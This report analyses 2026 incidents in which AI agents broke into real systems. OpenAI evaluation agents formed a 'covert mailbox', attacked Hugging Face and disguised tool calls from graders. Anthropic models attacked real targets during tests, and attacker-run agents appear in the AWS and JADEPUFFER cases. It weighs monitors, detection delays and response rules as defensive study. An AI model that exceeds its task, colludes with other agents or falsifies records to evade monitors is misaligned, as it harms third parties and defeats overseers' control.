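Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the counts add up to 17,613, which Hugging Face rounds to about 17,600. At the average rate on July 11, a responder who took 30 minutes to act would have let through about 160 actions. The actual number would depend on when those 30 minutes fell, because the agents worked in bursts.

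These figures are an imperfect measure of what Hugging Face could have detected. The company reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had used, as described in Schneier's quotation. The 4,914 actions on the first two days, 28% of the total, took place before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, so the company's internal monitors couldn't have stopped them.

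Most of the 17,600 actions failed or led nowhere, according to Fortune (2026). A monitor that checks for repeated errors can still use failed actions. The agents made their destructive calls to the cloud provider's API in a mode that only simulates the result. A monitor that detected only actual destruction would have missed these calls, even though the requests were revealing.

### How many agents took part

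METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts with full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

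OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined the attack.

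With so many agents involved, each one needed to do very little. Dividing the 7,677 actions on July 11 among 700 agents gives about 11 each, though this figure is rough because Hugging Face's log covers only part of the agents' work. A monitor might therefore have needed to group the agents by their shared credentials or message board.

Many agents stopped at the same time, around 01:30 on July 12, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not discussed running out of time or budget. This happened about 36 hours before Hugging Face cut access, and probably explains much of the fall in activity on July 12. The attack was therefore already weaker than at its peak when it was contained, and the number of recovered actions could easily have been much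 higher if those agents had kept running.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, and they found mistakes in its work. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. OpenAI chose the period they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report points out. The broad counts are probably sound because the researchers traced a sample of messages back to the transcripts and found well over 95% of them.

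### Speed or missed warnings

The start of the breach provides the best evidence that the agents were too fast. Working production credentials appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after a Hugging Face server first leaked internal data. Some of the logs described earlier take almost that long to arrive. A person reviewing an alert would have had little chance of preventing this theft. Only an inline check or a fix to the underlying flaw could have prevented it reliably.

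The later stages left more time. After the first command on a Hugging Face server, the agents took nearly four hours to gain full control of a machine. If a detector and a responder had together taken 35 minutes, as in the earlier example, they would have responded after about 190 agent actions at that day's average rate, with more than three hours to spare. Removing intruders with several stolen credentials could have taken much longer. Even so, Hugging Face had many hours in which a partial response would have limited the damage, and signals that could have prompted one.

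The evidence that warnings were missed is even stronger at OpenAI. By June 27, responders knew that the agents were communicating and using Artifactory to reach other systems. These were the main conditions for the later attack. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't receive this information, so the repair addressed the flaw the agents had used but left them able to build another message board.

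In OpenAI's defence, these warnings look clearer in hindsight. Its report doesn't give the number of other alerts responders were handling, and stopping one run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI paused its evaluations after July 5, but agents still reached the internet within a few hours of the restart. Wijk and colleagues date the earliest runs they studied to about 21:00 on July 7, only three hours before the agents gained access. An earlier pause would have helped only if staff had used it to find out how the agents were communicating and to close every route, not just the known ones.

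Neither explanation fully covers the days of the attack. OpenAI reports no alert from July 8 to July 13, while hundreds of its agents were using stolen credentials and discussing the attack in plain language. The company had records of this activity and a monitor that read agents' reasoning, which might have been able to interpret them. But it had focused the monitor on internal coding work, not on research and evaluation, and had not applied it to these agents.

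### Whether a reasoning monitor would have caught it

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation. It claims its current system would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The transcripts make this plausible. One agent described the message board in its reasoning as a "covert mailbox among agents", and others recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, about two days before the breach, 53 agents had posted there. A monitor that caught only 10% of such agents would have had a 99.6% chance of flagging at least one of the 53 if its errors were independent. The errors would probably have been correlated, because the agents ran on similar models and wrote about the same things, but the monitor would still have had many chances.

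False alarms were also less of a problem than in the earlier example, where 10 in 100,000 sessions were harmful. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of the total, and a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 86%. If it launched 90,000, precision would be 56%. The recall and false-positive rates are illustrative, but misbehaviour was common enough in this case for a fairly ordinary monitor to give useful alerts.

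There are several reasons not to treat OpenAI's claim as a test result. The company made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew which behaviour to look for. Its report doesn't specify which activity would have triggered the page or how many false pages the same settings would have produced in the preceding weeks. METR and Redwood didn't check the claim, because their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

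A monitor that reads transcripts could also have received false information. The agents tried to disguise their tool calls because they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors read. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

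The disguises were small tests, and the steps needed to set them up remained visible. The agents also made little effort to change their written reasoning, which often described the deception explicitly. Their reasoning was therefore better evidence than the tool records in this case. That may not last, since OpenAI later found in tests that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

The monitor might also accept an agent's justification. In one transcript, an agent opened a malicious request to change Hugging Face's private code and gave it an innocent-sounding description. The language model that summarised the transcript for the investigators didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second model suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the request. A security monitor that made the same mistake would treat approval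 from other attacking agents as authorisation.

OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks tool calls that need special permission. The check happens before the call runs, so the system can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for these experiments.

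It also argues that its production filters would have flagged the agents' responses as unsafe. But those filters would also have flagged ordinary work on ExploitGym, where the assigned task is to write attacks, so this is little evidence that they could distinguish an agent attacking its test target from one attacking Hugging Face.

### The new response rules

OpenAI's new procedure covers both detection and the decision that staff got wrong in June. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page.

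Under these rules, the July 19 alert would have required a decision by about 13:03, an hour after the alert and 100 minutes before the agents were reading the 956 secrets. The actual response began more than four and a half hours after that deadline. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it could have stopped them without first revoking every credential they had created.

The rules might have made less difference on June 27. Responders that day knew the port sweep was real but apparently thought it acceptable in a hacking test. If they had classed it as a false alarm for that reason, the new rule would have let the run continue. Much depends on how OpenAI defines a serious alert. It is developing a list of triggers that includes attempts to bypass restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents, which would fit what the responders found.

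An hour is also long compared with the pace of the attack. The earlier formula for actions before containment gives about 320 more recovered actions in that time, at the average rate on July 11. A pause one hour after the first leak from Hugging Face would have come about ten and a half hours before the agents ran their first command on its servers, but 34 minutes after they had shared the stolen credentials. In practice the pause could come later, because the first 30 minutes start only when a monitor has found something.

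OpenAI's other measures address some of these gaps. They include tools to stop a whole class of evaluations at once, more sensors on individual machines, and decoys. Decoys might have worked well here, since the agents collected and tried credentials they found on the internet. SANS also recommended decoys after the incident, arguing that agents struggle to tell real credentials from fake ones.

OpenAI's August report doesn't include results from using the new rules, such as how often staff were paged, how quickly they responded or how many pauses were unnecessary.

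## Other incidents: how fast agents acted and how late they were noticed

Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests between April and July 2026, and the company discovered this only when it reread its records in late July. Some intrusions by attackers' agents have been much faster. In one intrusion that researchers attribute partly to AI, the attacker gained administrator access to an AWS account about eight minutes after stealing a credential. Companies time these intrusions differently, and the most widely quoted times often cover only one step.

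### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Six of these runs led to unauthorised access, in three incidents. In each incident, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a machine to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

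In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, so in four runs it attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop at that point. In two of them, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

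In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into its systems.

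In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped on its own.

The earliest incident took place in April, 12 to 16 weeks before Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts on July 23. The others may have gone unnoticed for less time, since OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the incidents between April and July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected anything themselves.

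Stopping the evaluations on the day of discovery could only prevent new incidents, because the runs had presumably ended long before. The only fast intervention came from PyPI, whose security systems removed the package automatically. That limited its spread but couldn't recover the credentials the package had already copied, and Anthropic still didn't learn of the incident until its own review.

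### What a monitor could have noticed

Anthropic ran these models without the filters and monitoring it uses for its public models. It acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The network logs were probably the better source. A machine that is supposed to have no internet access should make no outside connections, so a monitor could have alerted on the first one without a baseline of normal behaviour. The scan of 9,000 targets would have been obvious in almost any flow log.

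These cases might have been harder than the OpenAI ones for a monitor that read the models' reasoning. OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but Anthropic's models mostly believed that everything they could reach belonged to the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because its systems showed the year 2026. A monitor that compared the transcript with the task, unlike one that checked network records, would have relied on the same false statement that there was no internet access, and could have accepted the model's argument.

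Anthropic's review also gives the total number of runs, which most incident reports don't. Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, less than half the rate of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier examples. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged about 1,410 harmless runs along with five or six harmful ones, for a precision of 0.4%. The true share of harmful runs could be higher, because Anthropic doesn't estimate how many its review missed. Four of the six runs also came from the same exercise, so different exercises might have produced a very different rate.

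Anthropic claims that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what the models did. It gives no test results for this, and those safeguards, like OpenAI's production filters, would probably have blocked the exercise too. Anthropic's more practical proposals are to monitor evaluation transcripts continuously, check its suppliers' environments more rigorously, and explain in the prompt which systems are in scope.

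### Administrator access in eight minutes

The fastest well-documented case in a cloud account happened on November 28, 2025. Brucato and Clark (2026), who work for the monitoring company Sysdig, reconstruct it from CloudTrail logs in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. The eight minutes are counted from when the attacker took a working credential that the victim had left in publicly readable storage.

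| Time since the theft | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 min | The attacker fails to assume some administrator roles but succeeds with three other roles |
| 8 min | The attacker alters a program that runs with administrator rights and uses it to create a key for an administrator |
| 11 min | The attacker creates a new administrator account |
| 58 min | The attacker begins using language models at the victim's expense |
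| 1 h 5 min | The attacker begins a wide search of stored secrets, databases and other services |
| 1 h 42 min | The attacker tries to rent expensive machines for training AI models |
| 1 h 51 min | The attacker loses access |

Eight minutes is therefore the time the attacker took to gain control, excluding the time spent finding the credential. Most of the later harm took place after 58 minutes. Brucato and Clark list several Sysdig detection rules that match the attacker's actions, but they don't say whether any raised an alert, who ended the access, or when that person first knew of the attack. Without those details, the 1 hour 51 minutes can't be divided into detection and response.

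If the record of the new administrator account had arrived after AWS's average delay of 5 minutes, a detector could have raised an alert 16 minutes into the attack. In the earlier example, a person working from log files took 30 minutes to make a revocation effective. At that speed, the attack would have ended after 41 minutes, 17 minutes before the attacker first used a language model. Automatic revocation through EventBridge would have ended it after about 14 minutes. Both responses would have come too late to prevent administrator access, but either could have prevented much of what followed.

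Acting sooner would also have made containment easier, because the attacker used 19 identities in total (14 role sessions and five users) and acquired several of them after the first hour. Even the late cut-off had some value, because the attacker had uploaded plans for another backdoor but lost access before setting it up.

The attacker left several signs of AI use. The malicious code had thorough error handling and comments in Serbian, and the attacker wrote it very quickly. One script referred to a code repository that doesn't exist. The attacker also tried to use account numbers from outside the organisation, two of which were just ascending and descending digits, and named one session "claude-session". These details make it likely that a language model wrote some of the code. They are weaker evidence that a model chose the steps, because a person could have asked a chatbot for each script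 and run it. Brucato and Clark's title calls the intrusion "AI-assisted", which fits the evidence better than their suggestion that a model made decisions in real time.

### A database theft with a long pause

The next case has better evidence that an agent was involved. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on May 10, 2026, in which the attacker entered through marimo, a tool for running code in a web browser, and took cloud credentials from the machine. The attacker used these to obtain a key to a gateway server, then copied an internal database through that server. Clark states that the whole chain took less than an hour, but his timeline runs from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, which is nearly 69 minutes.

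The attacker's pace varied within that time. The attacker began searching for credentials 30 seconds after the first connection, but didn't use the stolen cloud credentials until 62 minutes later. In Clark's timeline, that first use came 48 minutes after the marimo session ended, but his commentary gives a gap of four minutes. After returning, the attacker finished in less than six minutes, including 113 seconds on the gateway server.

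The best opportunity for monitoring came before the fast part of the attack. With an average log delay of 5 minutes, CloudTrail's record of the first cloud call would have arrived about 50 seconds before the theft ended. A sensor on the marimo machine could have recorded the search for credentials more than an hour earlier. A person who needed 30 minutes to respond would still have finished about half an hour before the attacker first used the stolen credentials. They would have had to replace the credentials as well as shut down the machine.

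Clark gives four reasons for thinking that an agent was composing commands during the attack:

- The attacker chose which database tables to copy although nothing on the gateway server identified the application.
- One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do".
- The commands separated and shortened their output in ways that help a program read it.
- The attacker took passwords and names from the output of earlier commands and used them in later ones.

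The first reason is weaker than Clark suggests. He argues that the attacker copied a table of credentials on a guess, but the attacker had requested a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and may have read its name there. He also describes the pace as "sub-second", but eight sessions in 113 seconds is an average of one every 14 seconds, and a person could paste prepared commands at that rate. The comment is more persuasive when combined with the reuse of earlier output, because the steps in a prepared script are already decided. Clark attributes only the later part of the attack to an agent, so the 69 minutes may include work by a person.

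### JADEPUFFER and the 31-second repair

Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to the attacker behind what it considers the first ransomware operation run by an AI agent. CyberScoop, a security news site, dates the attack to late June 2026. Clark (2026) describes in *JADEPUFFER* how the attacker entered through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and then attacked a separate production database server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once without saving it, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the records.

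The most quoted part of the report concerns an administrator account that the agent created on this server:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the failed login |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | The agent creates the account | 12 s before |
| 19:34:36 | The login fails | 0 |
| 19:34:48 | The agent tests two possible causes | 12 s |
| 19:35:07 | The agent sends a correction | 31 s |
| 19:35:18 | The login works | 42 s |

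The repair took 31 seconds, and the agent had a working login after 42. The 15-line fix addressed the cause of the failure. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to find the cause and write the new code. A person using a chatbot might come close to that speed once, but the attacker sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining the choice of targets. Clark also reports that the attacker acted on text that someone had planted on the target, which an ordinary scanning program wouldn't understand.

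Another of Clark's arguments is much less certain. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example in developer documentation, so a model might have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also works and has 737 past transactions, and Clark accepts that the attacker may control it.

People did more of the work than the first headlines suggested. In HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark explains that a person chose the victim and set up the servers. Someone had also obtained the database credentials in an earlier break-in and given them to the agent. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, who thinks the mistakes over the key and the Bitcoin address point to an unskilled human operator. An agent could still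 have done the technical work, but its timings don't measure the time needed to plan and carry out the whole attack.

Clark doesn't say how long the whole operation lasted, but he mentions sessions weeks apart. One search for a way out of the database server took about eight minutes. He also reports no alert or time of containment. The Langflow machine may have been a decoy. Clark doesn't call it one, but he refers to "planted" text and describes a stolen file as a "captured artifact". If it was a decoy, the researchers would have had good reason to watch the attacker instead of stopping them.

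The attacker later returned to the same Langflow machine, which was still exposed. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent tried to break out of an isolated environment. It wrote a series of scripts, each correcting a fault in the one before, and had a working version after about five and a half minutes. The gaps between versions ranged from 22 seconds to 2 minutes 24 seconds, so an attacker's agent can be much slower at one repair than at another. The average gap was nearly a minute, much longer than the one second per action in the earlier calculations, although each script performed several actions.

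### The cases compared

The table measures time to harm from the first relevant event in each report. It lists a delay as unknown when the published accounts don't establish it.

| Case | Time to harm | Detection delay | Response delay | Signal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, earliest incident | Unknown | 12 to 16 weeks | Tests stopped the same day, but the run had presumably ended | Review of old transcripts | Anthropic |
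| Anthropic's tests, malicious package | Within 1 h of publication | About 1 h until removal, including the response | Included in the previous column | PyPI's automatic security systems | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 26 min to working production credentials | Unknown | Unknown, last action after 57 h 36 min | Several weak signals | OpenAI, Hugging Face and noze |
| AWS intrusion, November 2025 | 8 min to administrator access | Unknown | Unknown, access ended after 1 h 51 min | Unknown | Brucato and Clark |
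| Database theft, May 2026 | 69 min to the end of the theft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Clark |
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | Unknown for the whole attack, 42 s from failed to working login | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Clark |

The reports describe the attackers' actions to the second but give no detection delay for any attacker's agent. Sysdig published its account of the November intrusion 67 days after the attack and its account of the May theft after 16 days, but these intervals can't be used to estimate detection delays because they depend on how long the company took to investigate and write.

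The developers' cases have longer known delays, partly because the developers could reread complete transcripts afterwards. A victim without such records might never learn when an intrusion began. Shane Barney of Keeper Security cites a company study in which 72% of organisations couldn't detect misuse of credentials in real time. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, the study also found that organisations often notice unauthorised privileged access only hours after it starts. This is consistent with the AWS case, although Keeper sells tools for protecting credentials and so benefits from the finding.

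### Why the reported cases are not typical

The intrusions in Anthropic's cases nearly went unnoticed, and therefore unreported. They might still be unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident.

Incident reports leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed yet, which makes detection delays look shorter than they are. Suppose 100 intrusions happen on the same day, and victims notice half of them after one day and the other half after 200 days. Someone who collects the reports after 100 days will find 50 cases with an average delay of one day, when the true average is about 100 days. Recent intrusions are the most affected, because the ones that take long to notice are still missing from the reports.

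Security companies also choose which of the attacks they observe to publish. Sysdig, which sells products to detect such attacks, reported all three attacks in the table. The Decoder found no independent confirmation of JADEPUFFER from the victim, the police or another security company. Help Net Security reports that Sysdig also cited the 31-second repair when it announced its AI Defense product, to argue that companies must stop an agent's actions before they finish. Sysdig doesn't say how many slower or unsuccessful intrusions it saw in the same months, so even if the repair is genuine, its cases can't show how fast a typical attacking agent is.

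Some support comes from outside Sysdig. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions, and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The scanning and theft followed prepared playbooks, while the agents dealt with technical problems without an operator. Google also sells security services, so its choice of cases may have a similar bias, but its investigators reached their conclusion separately from Sysdig.

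The way researchers identify agents creates another bias. They look for explanatory comments, invented details and very quick corrections. If an agent leaves no odd comments and works at an ordinary speed, investigators will probably attribute the attack to a person or a script. This leaves the careless and fast cases. Because Sysdig's researchers use speed as evidence that an agent was acting, citing the same cases as proof that agents are faster than people would be circular. Brucato and Clark expect invented details to become rarer as models improve, which would remove some of the better evidence of an agent's involvement.

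Single steps also attract more attention than whole intrusions. The May theft lasted 69 minutes, and its gateway phase took 113 seconds, less than 3% of that time. A defender who planned around the gateway phase would conclude that only an automatic block could help, although a person had about an hour to act over the whole intrusion.

Attacks that a monitor stops early are probably missing from incident reports too. If an inline check had blocked the first outside connection in Anthropic's tests, the company would have had a configuration error to fix and little reason to publish a report. PyPI's removal of the package became public only in an account of the harm it had failed to prevent. Readers can therefore learn a lot from incident reports about how monitoring fails, but very little about how often it succeeds.
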